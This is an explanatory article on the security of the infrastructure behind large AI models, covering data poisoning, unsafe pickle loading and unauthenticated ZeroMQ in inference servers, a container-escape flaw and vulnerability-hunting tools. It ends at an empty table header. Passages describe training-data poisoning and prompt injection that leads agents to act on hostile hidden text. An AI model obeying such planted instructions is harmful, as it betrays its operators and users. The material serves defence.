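# Securing the infrastructure of large AI models, from vulnerability detection to data integrity

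## What is the infrastructure of a large model, and what does it mean to secure its whole lifecycle?

A large AI model is a set of files containing numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights step by step until the model's predictions come close to the desired ones. AI infrastructure is the software, chips, storage and networks that developers use to train the model and serve it to users. Securing this infrastructure means keeping the weights, the training data and the service that runs on them private, unaltered and available for as long as the model exists.

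The infrastructure is large because a modern model does not fit on one chip. Models run on accelerators, which are chips specialised for the arithmetic of AI. Graphics processors (GPUs) are the most common kind. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many accelerators are needed for Llama 3.1, Meta's model with 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, the weights take up 810 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 accelerator has 80 gigabytes of memory, of which perhaps four-fifths is usable, so holding the model takes 13 of them. Training takes at least 102, because the machines must also store a correction for every weight (the gradients) and running statistics about past corrections. But the main constraint is time. Finishing the computation in 60 days would take roughly 18,500 H100s, and Meta reported using more than 16,000. Some newer models are several times larger.

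### The life of one model

The lifecycle starts with collecting data. Crawlers, which are programs that fetch web pages, gather text and images in bulk, and the developer adds books, code and sometimes its own users' conversations. Other programs then delete duplicates, remove details such as credit card numbers, and cut the text into tokens, the word fragments that a language model takes as input. A petabyte of English text makes about 250 trillion tokens, by the rule of thumb in *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026). People cannot read that much text, which makes room for data poisoning, in which an attacker adds or alters training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants. Google's *Secure AI Development Primer* distinguishes direct poisoning, in which someone changes the dataset itself, from indirect poisoning, in which someone plants material on public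 websites before crawlers collect it. A bug in an automatic labelling program can do similar damage without an attacker.

For training, a scheduler reserves the accelerators, and a program built on a framework such as PyTorch divides the model and the data among them. In each step, the accelerators process a batch of roughly one to ten million tokens, exchange gradients over the network and update the weights. An intruder who can run code on these machines can read the training data and the credentials for other systems. The intruder's traffic may be hard to pick out because training normally involves reading disks and opening network connections. If the job has permission to write to shared storage, the intruder can alter data that later models will use. Faulty hardware can also corrupt the weights by producing wrong results without raising an error, a problem called silent data corruption.

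A training run lasts weeks or months and machines fail during it, so the training program regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and training state at that moment. After a failure, training resumes from the latest checkpoint. Each checkpoint is also a complete copy of the model that a thief could steal, and anyone who alters one alters everything later trained from it. Loading a checkpoint can also be risky because it involves deserialisation, which turns a stored file or message back into program objects and, in unsafe formats, can run code hidden in the file.

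Before release, the developer picks a checkpoint, tests it, and often has people rate its answers. Those ratings usually feed another round of training, so dishonest raters can poison the model, just as dishonest web pages can. The developer then converts the weights into a format for distribution and uploads them to a store where other machines or the public can download them. Someone with access to the conversion program or the store could swap the file. Hashes and digital signatures guard against this. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any bit of the file changes. A digital signature is a cryptographic proof that the holder of a given key approved exactly this file. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, requires developers who share model components to publish hashes for them.

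Users interact with a model at the serving stage. An inference server is a program, such as vLLM or SGLang, that loads a model and answers many users' requests at once. It stores intermediate results in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute text it has already processed. The cache grows with the length and number of conversations, and it contains traces of what users wrote. An attacker might exploit a flaw in the server to run code on it, try to read other people's data, or flood it with requests that need a lot of computation. An attacker can also steal a model's capabilities more slowly, without breaking in, by sending a very large number of ordinary queries and training an imitation on the answers.

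Deployed models and the software around them need updates. An update may fix a vulnerability, but the channel that delivers it can also deliver a tampered model or framework. ETSI advises developers to treat a major update as a new model and repeat the security tests. Correcting a model's behaviour can take weeks or months if it requires fresh data and retraining. Google notes that developers may fall back on filtering the model's inputs and outputs in the meantime.

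Retiring a model mostly means deleting its data. Anyone who acquires a disk that still holds the weights can copy them. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, lists three ways to clean a drive before reuse or disposal: destroying the key that decrypts it, erasing its blocks, or writing over the data. Records about the model are worth keeping longer than the weights, because other models built from it may still be in use.

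### The four zones of an AI data centre

The stages above describe the model over time. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describes the layout of the machines by adapting a four-zone plan first made for scientific supercomputers.

The computing zone contains the accelerators, the fast networks that join them and the software that runs on them. Data preparation, training and inference happen here. The data storage zone holds training data and checkpoints. It ranges from fast local disks to object storage, which is cheap and has very large capacity. Object storage keeps each item whole under a unique identifier and supports few operations beyond storing and retrieving items.

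Everything that enters or leaves passes through the access zone. It checks the identity of users and administrators and brings in outside datasets. It also runs an AI gateway, a program that receives requests, routes them to inference servers and often logs both question and answer. A supercomputer has a similar zone, but it serves a limited group of scientists, while a popular model takes requests from the public. Guo and Tomlinson therefore expect a large model's access zone to face more threats.

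The management zone holds the tools staff use to configure the machines, schedule jobs, manage accounts and watch for intrusions. It also connects, over a separate network, to the management controllers, which are small separate computers on the server boards that can restart, reconfigure and update the servers. Because a controller works independently of its server's operating system, reinstalling that system may not remove an attacker who has reached the controller. Someone who controls the management zone can also reconfigure the other three zones.

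Power, cooling and the building itself lie outside this plan, although a failure of any of them would stop the work.

### Links inside a rack, between racks and between sites

The distance between machines determines both how they connect and who could intercept their traffic. Within a server or rack, dedicated links such as Nvidia's NVLink join accelerators so tightly that they behave almost like one machine. Engineers call this scale-up, and call the wider network that joins separate machines scale-out. Xu and colleagues point out that a scale-up system can extend over several racks, so the rack is only an approximate boundary between the two.

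To move data between racks, most training clusters rely on RDMA (remote direct memory access), which lets one machine read or write another's memory without involving that machine's processor. Ordinary networking passes data through the operating system, which copies it several times. RDMA avoids those copies, but it also bypasses the point where an operating system would normally inspect traffic. InfiniBand, a specialised network, has RDMA built in, and RoCE provides it over Ethernet. Avesani and colleagues call this accelerator-to-accelerator network the backend, and distinguish it from a frontend network that carries datasets, checkpoints, logs and administrators' commands. An intruder on the backend is close to gradients and activations, the intermediate results of the computation, while an intruder on the frontend is close to whole datasets and models in transit.

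NVLink is proprietary, and its traffic is hard to observe without special equipment. Standard tools can capture traffic from the newer version of RoCE, which helps defenders monitor the network and would presumably also help an intruder who had gained access to it.

Developers spread training over several sites when one site runs short of power, cooling or space, or when the law requires data to stay in a particular country. The links between sites have longer delays and less capacity, and Inam, Bhavsar and colleagues (2026) observe in *ScaleAcross* that RoCE does not extend naturally over such distances. Some operators lay dedicated optical fibre, but the cable still runs outside the secured sites, where someone could intercept the traffic or impersonate the site at the other end. Operators usually protect the traffic with standard encryption, using MACsec for a single Ethernet link and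 IPsec for a path across an IP network.

### Three goals of security

NIST's *information security*, a glossary entry that draws on US law, names three goals.

- Confidentiality means that only authorised people can see or disclose information. A competitor who copies the weights from a storage server breaches it.
- Integrity means that nobody modifies or destroys information improperly. It fails when an attacker slips altered documents into a training set.
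- Availability means that people can reach and use information reliably and on time. A flood of requests that leaves an inference server unable to answer its customers is a breach of availability.

The goals can conflict. Frequent checkpoints improve availability, because a failed run loses less work, but they create more copies of the model that someone could steal. Similarly, a developer that keeps detailed logs of users' requests to catch attackers has another store of private text to protect.

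### Where harm comes from

Outside attackers range from criminals to governments. They often enter through a vulnerability, a flaw in software that lets someone do what its makers did not intend. Once a flaw is public, it normally receives a CVE, an identifier in a shared catalogue. According to the CVE Program's *About CVE*, the catalogue has one record for each vulnerability so that specialists know they are discussing the same one. A zero-day is a vulnerability still unknown to the people who could fix it. Defenders and attackers both look for such flaws by fuzzing, or running a program on many automatically varied inputs to see what breaks.

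Companies that rent shared machines also face risks from other customers. If the operator does not clear an accelerator's memory between jobs, the next customer may find remnants of the last one's data. A customer might also break out of the software partition that is supposed to contain its programs. Guo and Tomlinson describe a trust problem among three parties that cannot simply take each other at their word. Users want their data kept private, the model's owner wants its weights kept safe, and the data centre's operator has to guard against code that either of them brings in. Confidential computing addresses part of this problem by using hardware isolation to hide data from the machine's operator during processing. It relies on attestation, in which the hardware signs a report of what the machine is running that a remote party can check.

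Insiders are employees, contractors and administrators who already have the access that outsiders must steal. They can cause harm deliberately or by mistake. Guo and Tomlinson also count AI agents as insiders. An agent is a program in which a model chooses and carries out actions, such as running commands or editing files, with permissions someone has granted it. It can misjudge a task or follow hostile instructions hidden in the text it reads. The second problem is called prompt injection. Google compares it to SQL injection, an older attack on web applications in which someone enters database commands where the program expects plain data.

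Suppliers provide chips, network equipment and firmware (the software built into a device), along with open-source packages, datasets and pretrained models. A developer that buys or downloads any of these also takes on any problems introduced at the supplier.

Faulty hardware can disrupt training or corrupt a model without any attacker. In the largest clusters, machines fail daily and sometimes hourly. An obvious failure delays the run, which must go back to a checkpoint or recompute the lost part. Silent data corruption is harder to deal with, and the tools against tampering do little about it. If a chip miscalculates a weight before the training program saves the file, the file's hash will still match even though the weight is wrong.

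### Why a check at one stage depends on the stages before it

As that last case shows, securing the full lifecycle includes examining what each stage inherits from earlier ones, because anyone who checks a model late in its life is assuming that the earlier stages were secure. This adds to ordinary security practice, which protects each system separately, with access controls on storage, patches for servers and encryption on links. All of that still applies to AI infrastructure.

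Suppose an attacker alters a few thousand documents on a public website shortly before a crawler visits. The developer hashes the dataset when it arrives, and every later comparison succeeds because the hash was computed from the altered documents. Training runs without error. The developer signs the finished weights, and the inference server verifies the signature before loading them. Every check works as designed, but the model may still have learned what the attacker wanted. Other checks can miss an attack in the same way.

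| Check | What it establishes | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of a dataset | Nobody has changed the data since the hashing | The data was sound on arrival |
| Signature on weights | The key holder approved this exact file | The data, software and hardware that produced it |
| Testing before release | The model behaved acceptably on the tests | The tests cover whatever an attacker planted |
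| Attestation of a server | The machine runs the expected software | The expected software has no serious flaws |

Google considers it impossible to analyse a model's weights by hand because there are so many, and recommends treating a model as a program whose behaviour a small change can alter unpredictably. So developers have to trust the earlier stages and rely on provenance, a record of where data or a file came from and what was done to it. ETSI expects that developers will discover poisoned public data only after training, if at all. It therefore asks them to document how they obtained such data, and recommends recording at least the source and the date and time. NSA suggests a signed ledger that allows additions but no deletions, so that no single party can rewrite the history unnoticed. Guo and Tomlinson want the record to follow data from its arrival to its influence on the weights,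 but acknowledge that it is hard to log that much without slowing the machines.

A record of this kind is useful mostly after a compromise has been discovered. When a developer learns that a source was hostile, or that an intruder had been inside a training cluster, they can use the record to find which models used that source or passed through that cluster, and which later models other teams built on top of them. Without it, the developer has to treat every model from the period as suspect, and fixing a large model may require retraining it. The record does not make poisoned data harmless, and it may not even reveal the poisoning.

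## What security flaws occur in the software that trains and serves models?

Most of the publicly known flaws in this software are familiar kinds of programming mistakes. The broadest evidence comes from GitHub's database of security advisories, which are notices that a particular open-source package has a flaw. Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, searched the advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 for terms such as "llm", "openai", "langchain" and "vllm", and found 295, covering 133 packages.

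Advisories carry labels from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of software weakness. The 295 advisories use 99 different labels. The three most common are code injection, with 24 occurrences, and command injection and unsafe deserialisation, with 22 each. Together, these three cover less than a quarter of the advisories. Injection happens when a program inserts outside text into something that it then executes, such as its own source code or a command to another program. A narrower label for operating-system command injection appears 19 times, as does cross-site scripting, in which the inserted text runs in another user's browser.

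Shifat and colleagues conclude that software built around language models inherits conventional weaknesses, and they found no new type of coding mistake specific to it. Their sample is somewhat noisy. By their own count, 35 of the advisories concern packages that matched a keyword but have little to do with language models, and the figures above include them. However, in a random sample of 100 from the other 260, injection and deserialisation were again the most common flaws.

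A bigger problem is that the CWE catalogue describes known mistakes, so sorting flaws into it tends to give conventional answers. The study partly addresses this by labelling the 100 advisories a second time, using a list of ten risks specific to language-model applications from OWASP, a software security non-profit. Supply-chain risk applied to 44 of them, excessive agency (a model with more permissions or autonomy than is safe) to 20, and prompt injection to 18. In seven advisories, hostile text in a prompt shaped the model's output, the program didn't check that output, and a component with permission to act received it. The last step may be an ordinary command injection, but a developer who looks only for places where user input reaches a command directly could miss it, because the text passes through the model first.

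Many of the packages in the study are tools for building applications on top of models. The cases below come from the software that trains and serves the models themselves.

### Model files that can run code

Python programs often save objects with a module called pickle. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the objects, and these can include an instruction to call a function named in the file. This lets pickle save almost any object, but it also lets whoever wrote the file choose what code the loading program will run. PyTorch's standard file format relies on pickle, so a file of weights in that format can also contain instructions to run malicious code.

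LLaMA-Factory, a popular tool for further training of existing models, had a flaw of this kind, CVE-2025-53002. *PYSEC-2026-1576*, an entry in the open vulnerability database OSV, describes the steps involved. A user enters the location of a checkpoint on a web page, and the tool passes it to the training process. That process uses the location to fetch an additional file from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. The file holds the value head, a small extra layer that outputs a score and that some training methods need. The training process opens the file with PyTorch's general loader, without turning on the loader's restricted mode.

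The location could in effect select code to run on the training machine, although the user thinks of it as a choice of data. GitLab's *CVE-2025-53002* (2025) rates the flaw 8.3 out of 10 for severity and calls the attack stealthy because the victim sees no sign of it. The flaw affected all versions up to 0.9.3, and Debian's *CVE-2025-53002* lists 0.9.4 as the fixed version.

PyTorch's restricted mode loads only arrays of numbers and a short list of simple objects. It was off by default before PyTorch 2.6. LLaMA-Factory accepted any PyTorch version from 2.0 onwards, as GitLab notes, so the same copy of the tool could be exploitable on one machine and safe on another with a newer PyTorch. Restricted loading works with most existing files, but some legitimate checkpoints contain objects that aren't on the list. These fail to load, and the quickest fix is to turn the restriction off.

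Safer file formats contain no instructions. The best known is safetensors, which Hugging Face developed. A safetensors file begins with a header that gives the name, number type, shape and position of each array, and the raw numbers follow. To load it, a program reads the header, checks that the positions make sense and copies the numbers into memory. The format cannot express a function call, so safe loading does not depend on a correct list of permitted functions.

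Such a format, however, holds little besides arrays. A training checkpoint also contains settings, counters and the state of the data loader, and developers who want the same protection for these have to store them separately in another data-only format. The program that reads the header can also have bugs, particularly if it uses a size or position from the file without checking it. A safe format does not protect against poisoned weights.

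### Internal services without authentication

Deserialisation is also dangerous when programs exchange messages. An inference server for a large model usually consists of several processes, often on several machines, with a scheduler that assigns work to the others. Many projects connect these processes with ZeroMQ, a messaging library. Its Python version includes a function that receives a message and unpickles it. If the connection has no authentication, anyone who can reach it over the network can send a message that runs code.

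In 2024 the security company Oligo found this combination in Llama Stack, Meta's framework for building applications on its Llama models. Meta fixed it, and Oligo began looking for the same pattern elsewhere. Oligo's *ShadowMQ* describes nearly identical code in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, Modular's Max Server and Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve. Developers had copied some of it directly. SGLang's developers state in a comment at the top of the vulnerable file that they adapted it from vLLM, and Modular had borrowed from both.

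The projects dealt with the problem in different ways. The table gives the position in November 2025, when Oligo published its account.

| Project | Response |
|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | Replaced pickle with JSON, a data-only text format |
| vLLM | Made a newer engine without the flaw the default |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | Added a check that each message comes from a holder of a secret key |
| Modular Max Server | Replaced pickle with msgpack, a compact data-only format |
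| SGLang | Made incomplete fixes |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | Had not fixed it |

Meta's and Modular's repairs are more thorough than NVIDIA's because they allow messages to contain only data, so it no longer matters much who sent them. NVIDIA's check rejects senders who lack the key, but an intruder who steals the key from one machine could presumably still run code on the others.

The seriousness of such a flaw depends largely on who can reach the connection. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025) lists two severity scores for the original Meta flaw, 6.3 and 9.3 out of 10, and different assumptions about access may explain part of the gap. If an unauthenticated connection is on a private network that only trusted staff and machines can enter, an attacker usually needs some other failure to reach it, whereas anyone can reach it on the public internet. Oligo Security,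 which sells a product that detects this sort of attack, searched for ZeroMQ connections reachable from the internet and found thousands, some of which clearly belonged to inference servers in production. Many kinds of software use ZeroMQ, so we can't infer from the total how many vulnerable inference servers there were, but the search shows that some operators don't keep their inference servers on private networks.

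Official instructions sometimes lead users to expose connections that the software keeps local by default. In SGLang, the scheduler for generating images and other media normally accepts connections only from the same machine. But every serving example in the official installation guide changes that setting so that the scheduler listens on all networks, according to the security blog Antiproof's *Three RCEs in SGLang*.

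The pattern kept turning up in SGLang after Oligo's account. In March 2026 CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of vulnerabilities, described more unsafe uses of pickle in SGLang, including one in a ZeroMQ message broker that an attacker could exploit without logging in. Version 0.5.10 fixed them. Another CERT/CC notice describes the same combination of pickle and ZeroMQ in SGLang's backup system for models that spread their work over many accelerators. That system is dangerous only when an operator has turned it on and others can reach it over the network. CERT/CC advises developers to avoid pickle entirely, which seems right because fixing one use has often left others in place.

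Operators also leave inference servers open to the public. In February 2025, the Chinese security company QiAnXin (2025) reported that 88.9% of the self-hosted models in its internet monitoring accepted requests from anyone. Outsiders could use these models for free and, in some cases, access data or delete model files. Internet monitoring doesn't cover servers on private networks, so the share among all self-hosted models is surely lower. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, an empirical study of publicly reachable model services, lists insecure defaults and misconfiguration as frequent causes of this exposure.

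### Customers who share a machine

Cloud companies often run several customers' programs on one machine with accelerators, each in its own container. A container packages a program with the files it needs and gives it a restricted view of the machine. All the containers on a machine share the core of the host's operating system, whereas a virtual machine has its own operating system.

A container needs help from the host to use an NVIDIA accelerator, because the drivers are outside the container. While a container is starting, NVIDIA's Container Toolkit runs small programs called hooks on the host, with high privileges, to set up access to the drivers and chips. *NVIDIAScape* describes CVE-2025-23266, a flaw discovered by Wiz researchers in which one of these hooks inherited environment variables from the container. These are named settings that a program receives when it starts, and some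 of them affect which code it loads. Because the customer writes the container's settings, a customer could run their own code inside a privileged process on the host.

From there, the customer could take over the machine and read or alter the data and models of everyone else on it. The attack worked because the toolkit let settings from an untrusted source reach a trusted program, and it didn't require corrupting memory or guessing a password. NVIDIA published a fix in July 2025, two months after Wiz demonstrated the flaw at Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking contest.

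To exploit the flaw, an attacker needs to get a container started on the machine. Wiz points out that this can happen on a host with no public connection, for instance if a developer runs an image from an untrustworthy source, so the usual advice to prioritize internet-facing machines doesn't help much. In a cloud that rents out shared accelerators, any customer who can supply a container already meets the requirement. TechRepublic's *Critical Flaw in NVIDIA AI Toolkit Puts Cloud Services at Risk* reports Wiz's estimate that the flaw affected 37% of cloud environments. That figure doesn't measure how many of them let strangers run containers beside other people's models, where the danger was greatest.

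Wiz had found a similar escape in the same toolkit in 2024, and had used comparable flaws to reach customer data at the cloud companies Replicate and DigitalOcean. Its researchers therefore advise against relying on containers alone to separate customers, and recommend at least one stronger barrier, such as virtual machines. An attacker who escapes a container would then still be inside a virtual machine that belongs to the same customer, so one mistake in a setup program doesn't expose every customer on the host. Virtual machines are less flexible, because it is harder to divide an accelerator among them than among containers. Neither containers nor virtual machines prevent leaks between users through the KV cache of a shared inference server.

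### Ordinary bugs in inference servers

Many failures of inference servers involve no attacker. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines*, examined bugs in five widely used programs: llama.cpp, vLLM, DeepSpeed, MLC-LLM and TensorRT-LLM. They took a random sample for each program from about 2,500 bug reports closed on GitHub as of December 2024. After they removed reports that weren't really bugs or gave too little information, 929 remained. Two of the researchers classified each bug by its effect and cause, using the reports, source code and developers' discussions.

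About 65% of the symptoms were crashes. Unexpected output made up 13% and features that didn't work 11%, and the rest were poor performance, hangs and silent errors. The researchers identified 28 root causes. Errors in the program's functions, such as an incorrectly implemented algorithm, accounted for 41% of cases. Another 29% came from the environment, usually an incompatible chip or library version, and 23% from configuration. Mistakes in handling input and output, and in managing memory and other resources, accounted for about 4% each.

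The study doesn't classify these as security flaws, but an attacker could exploit some of them. In one case, vLLM crashed when it received a request for output in certain structured formats. In another, a malformed setting in a request made llama.cpp hang. Anyone who discovered such a request could send it repeatedly to keep a public service down. Liu and colleagues single out the four cases of incorrectly released memory, because such errors can corrupt memory and make an attack possible.

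Bugs can also damage a model's integrity. In eight cases, a tool for converting models to another format or a lower precision produced a file that looked complete but was wrong, and gave no warning. In one of these cases, llama.cpp converted a model file that was already broken.

Bugs were distributed similarly in all five programs, with correlations between programs above 0.9 for symptoms and above 0.5 for root causes. The symptom correlation is less striking than it looks, because there are only six kinds of symptom and crashes are the most common overall. The researchers left out reports that were still open, so the sample may underrepresent bugs that developers found hard to solve. More than a third of symptoms were something other than a crash, and a test that only checks for crashes would miss them.

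### Why the same flaws recur

Explanations for these flaws come mostly from the people who found them and are partly guesswork. Oligo Security mainly blames the pressure for speed. Open-source AI projects compete on performance, and reusing a fast component saves weeks of work. The documentation for the unsafe ZeroMQ function rarely warned about the risk, and Oligo adds that AI coding assistants tend to reproduce common examples whether or not they are secure. Wiz likewise blames the rapid introduction of new AI tools.

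Copying is the best documented of these causes because the evidence is in the files, but it doesn't explain every flaw. LLaMA-Factory's flaw came more from supporting old versions of PyTorch, which had unsafe defaults, and NVIDIA's came more from an overlooked detail in how containers start.

The move from research to production probably matters too. vLLM came out of the University of California, Berkeley, and MLC-LLM out of Carnegie Mellon University. A research group that runs its own experiments on its own cluster can reasonably do without authentication between processes. The same code is riskier at a company that serves the public, or on a network with thousands of other machines. SGLang's list of adopters includes xAI, LinkedIn and several of the largest cloud companies. Sarathi-Serve, by contrast, is a research framework, so it may not matter much that Microsoft left it unrepaired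 unless someone deploys it or copies from it.

These findings don't show that AI software is less secure than other software. Shifat and colleagues had no comparison group of ordinary packages, and Oligo searched for a pattern it already knew. Popular inference servers also attract many researchers, which raises the number of known flaws regardless of the quality of the code.

Copying code makes vulnerabilities harder to repair. Companies commonly use scanners that compare the names and versions of their packages with published advisories. Such a scanner can flag a vulnerable version of vLLM, but it will miss the same flaw in a file that another project copied from vLLM and distributes under its own name. Until someone publishes a separate advisory for the second project, its users get no warning, so somebody has to search the code itself for the vulnerable pattern.

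## How are these flaws found?

The quickest way to look for vulnerabilities is to check which software is running and compare it with a list of known flaws. AI-Infra-Guard, an open-source scanner from the Chinese company Tencent, does this for AI software. The user enters the network address of a running service, such as a vLLM server. The scanner sends requests to the service and compares the replies with a library of fingerprints, which are details that identify the program. It then reads the program's version number and lists the CVEs that affect that version. According to *A.I.G*, Tencent's guide to the tool, the scanner recognises over 100 AI components and covers more than 1,600 CVEs.

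Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Securing the AI Agent*, explain why general-purpose scanners do badly at finding these flaws. Many AI programs are too new to be in the scanners' fingerprint libraries, and the version numbers are irregular. llama.cpp builds have names like b7824, while other projects release development snapshots or a version simply called "latest" that keeps changing. A scanner built for ordinary version numbers can't determine whether such a build came before or after a fix, so it may raise false alarms or miss real flaws. AI-Infra-Guard first converts the irregular numbers into a form it can compare.

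Yang and colleagues expect almost no false alarms from this kind of matching, but that depends on the rules being correct. In July 2026 Tencent deleted four CVE rules that had no matching fingerprint and corrected others whose names were capitalised differently from the fingerprint's. Some of these rules may never have flagged anything. Another part of AI-Infra-Guard, which checks add-on packages for AI agents, had a more serious gap. It skipped compiled Python files, so an attacker could hide malicious code in one and the scanner would still report the package as safe, as OSV's *CVE-2026-84809* describes.

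A version scanner helps an operator decide which machines to update, but even with perfect rules it can find only flaws already published for the program it is checking. It can't detect a zero-day, or a flaw copied from vLLM into a project with no advisory of its own.

### Searching for variants of a known flaw

If developers keep solving the same problems in similar ways, a flaw published in one project can help researchers find similar flaws in others. In *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much AI projects have in common, then built a tool that uses those similarities to find flaws. They collected 688 GitHub repositories of reusable AI software, leaving out tutorials and end-user applications. More than half (373) are frameworks for building agents, 149 serve models, and only 21 are training software and general platforms. The field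 is growing quickly, with 262 of the repositories created in 2025 and 148 in the first three months of 2026.

Dong and colleagues looked more closely at seven training frameworks, including LLaMA-Factory and a similar tool called ms-swift. Six of the seven have code for recovering from checkpoints, and six connect to vLLM. The researchers identified these features from file names and locations, so the comparison shows that the programs do similar jobs, but not that their code is similar.

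They also gathered 251 vulnerabilities disclosed since January 2024, of which 232 had enough public detail to show how an attacker would trigger them. Several patterns recurred across projects:

| Pattern | Vulnerabilities | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that exhaust a server's memory or computing time | 16 | 4 |
| Ways around access controls | 13 | 4 |
| Servers that fetch any web address an attacker supplies | 11 | 7 |
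| Unsafe deserialisation when loading a model | 9 | 5 |

All 251 come from 18 projects, so the counts are weak evidence of how common the same flaws are in the other repositories. A pattern can also recur many times within one project. In llama_index, a library that connects models to databases, the researchers found more than 17 variants of one SQL injection flaw in modules for different databases.

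Their tool, InfraScope, takes a published flaw and looks for equivalents elsewhere. It divides the work among three AI agents.

1. The modelling agent describes the known flaw in terms of what the attacker controls, how that input travels through the program, which check is missing and what dangerous operation it reaches. This is more specific than a label such as "unsafe deserialisation", but it doesn't depend on the names of particular files or functions. The agent also sorts the files of the target program into roles, such as checkpoint loading or web interface. CodeQL, a conventional tool for analysing code, works out which parts call which.
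2. The inspection agent searches the target. It starts with the parts that do the same job as the ones affected by the known flaw, continues with parts that call them or that they call, and leaves the rest until last. A language model can hold only a limited amount of text at once, so the agent keeps separate notes on the files it has finished and the ideas it has rejected.
3. The verification agent checks each candidate against the code. It asks whether an attacker can really reach the dangerous operation and whether some protection blocks the way. Where it can, it writes a small test exploit and runs it in an isolated container. This step matters because language models sometimes report paths through the code that don't exist.

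The ms-swift case shows why the description has to be more flexible than a search for matching code. The researchers started from CVE-2025-53002, the LLaMA-Factory flaw in which a model's location could select code to run. In LLaMA-Factory, a chain of function calls connects the web page to the unsafe loader. ms-swift has a similar page and loader, but its page builds a text command and has the operating system run it, which starts a separate process that loads the file. A tool that traces only direct function calls can miss the flaw because no such calls connect the page to the loader. InfraScope found it by looking for the same sequence of events, and ms-swift now has an advisory for it.

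To test the tool more broadly, Dong and colleagues used eight published flaws as starting points and 20 repositories as targets. They gave the same task to Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, and to Vulnhalla, which uses a language model to filter CodeQL's results. People then judged each candidate.

| Tool | True reports | False reports | Precision | Known flaws missed | Tokens used |
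|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfraScope | 24 | 7 | 77% | 45 | 52 million |
| Claude Code | 25 | 39 | 39% | 44 | 384 million |
| Vulnhalla | 10 | 16 | 38% | 59 | 15 million |

InfraScope's precision, the share of its reports that are true, is 24 out of 31. Claude Code found one more real flaw but produced more than five times as many false reports and used about seven times as many tokens. For a small team of volunteer maintainers who have to read every report, the difference in false reports probably matters more than the extra flaw.

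It is much harder to say how many flaws the tools missed. InfraScope found 35% of the 69 real flaws in the benchmark. But the benchmark pools the tools' own reports, so it leaves out any flaw that they all missed. InfraScope's share of all the flaws present could therefore be much lower. The three tools' true reports total only 59, so even if no two tools found the same flaw, at least ten of the 69 must have come from somewhere else, and the paper doesn't explain where.

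Many of InfraScope's known misses came from stopping early, because the researchers limited it to three rounds of inspection per repository. In GPT-SoVITS, the speech program with the most missed flaws, InfraScope never opened several of the relevant files. When the researchers raised the limit, it reported those flaws after the eighth round, at roughly three times the cost. The false reports came mostly from misunderstanding what a program is for. One of them concerned a notebook in Nvidia's simulator Isaac Sim, where a test exploit works but the notebook is meant to run whatever code its user types.

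InfraScope found over 20 previously unknown flaws across the benchmark and a separate test on OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. By the time of the paper, developers had acknowledged 11 of them, and four had CVEs, including three in Nvidia's training framework NeMo. InfraScope needed some human help with OpenClaw. Its list of roles didn't suit that program, its agent drifted into irrelevant code, and it found the third of three flaws only after the researchers corrected a label by hand. Both tests used DeepSeek-V3.2, a model from 2025, and a more capable model would probably do better.

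### Fuzzing with overlapping requests

InfraScope still needs a known flaw to start from. Fuzzing doesn't, but ordinary fuzzers mainly look for crashes caused by malformed input, and an inference server can fail without crashing or receiving malformed input. The server processes many users' requests in batches, and these requests share the KV cache and the scheduler that decides what runs next. A request might be valid and harmless alone but cause a failure when it overlaps with particular others.

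*Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents GRIEF, a fuzzer built for this situation. Its test input is a timetable of valid requests, called a trace. A trace might send one request, send another with the same opening text five milliseconds later, and cancel the first while the server is still working on it. GRIEF varies the timing, adds or removes events, and splices pieces of different traces together. It keeps the traces that cause odd behaviour or put the server under heavy pressure, and builds new ones from them. It can also repeat the same prompt at different moments and alongside different requests, so if the answer changes, the wording of the prompt can't be the reason.

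After every trace, GRIEF checks for crashes, requests that never finish, long delays before the first token, damaged output, and cache memory that the server has not released. If the server reports its cache activity, GRIEF can also check whether the server has reused a cached block for the wrong text. GRIEF reports this kind of cache anomaly only if it recurs in at least two-thirds of repeat runs.

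A changed answer is suspicious, but it may be innocent. Computers round numbers, and a server may add the same numbers in a different order when it processes a different batch. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can decide between them, and everything after that point may come out differently. GRIEF therefore replays the trace with randomness turned off, asks the server for token probabilities, and applies a rule:

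1. Find the first token at which the original answer and the replayed answer differ. If they don't differ, dismiss the case.
2. At that position, look up the probabilities from the replay. Subtract the logarithm of the original token's probability from the logarithm of the replayed token's probability.
3. If the original token is among the *N* most likely tokens and the difference is smaller than a tolerance ε, dismiss the case as a near-tie. Otherwise, treat it as a real fault in the server.

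As an invented example, let *N* be 5 and ε be 0.5, with natural logarithms. Suppose the original answer was "The meeting is on Tuesday" and the replay gives "The meeting is on Thursday". In the replay, "Thursday" has a probability of 0.90 and "Tuesday" 0.001. The difference is ln(0.90/0.001), or about 6.8, which is far above the tolerance and unlikely to come from rounding, so GRIEF reports a fault. Suppose instead that the original began "The meeting is" and the replay begins "The meeting takes", with probabilities of 0.40 for "is" and 0.42 for "takes". The difference is ln(0.42/0.40), or about 0.05, so GRIEF dismisses the case.

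A higher tolerance hides more real corruption, while a lower one flags more rounding noise. Zhao and colleagues describe their rule as conservative but don't give the values they used.

They ran campaigns of eight hours each on vLLM and SGLang, using a very small model of half a billion weights so that they could test many traces quickly. The paper reports 15 vulnerabilities, of which the servers' developers had confirmed 10 and two had CVEs. Its own table of findings adds up to only 13:

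| Type of failure | vLLM | SGLang | Total | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
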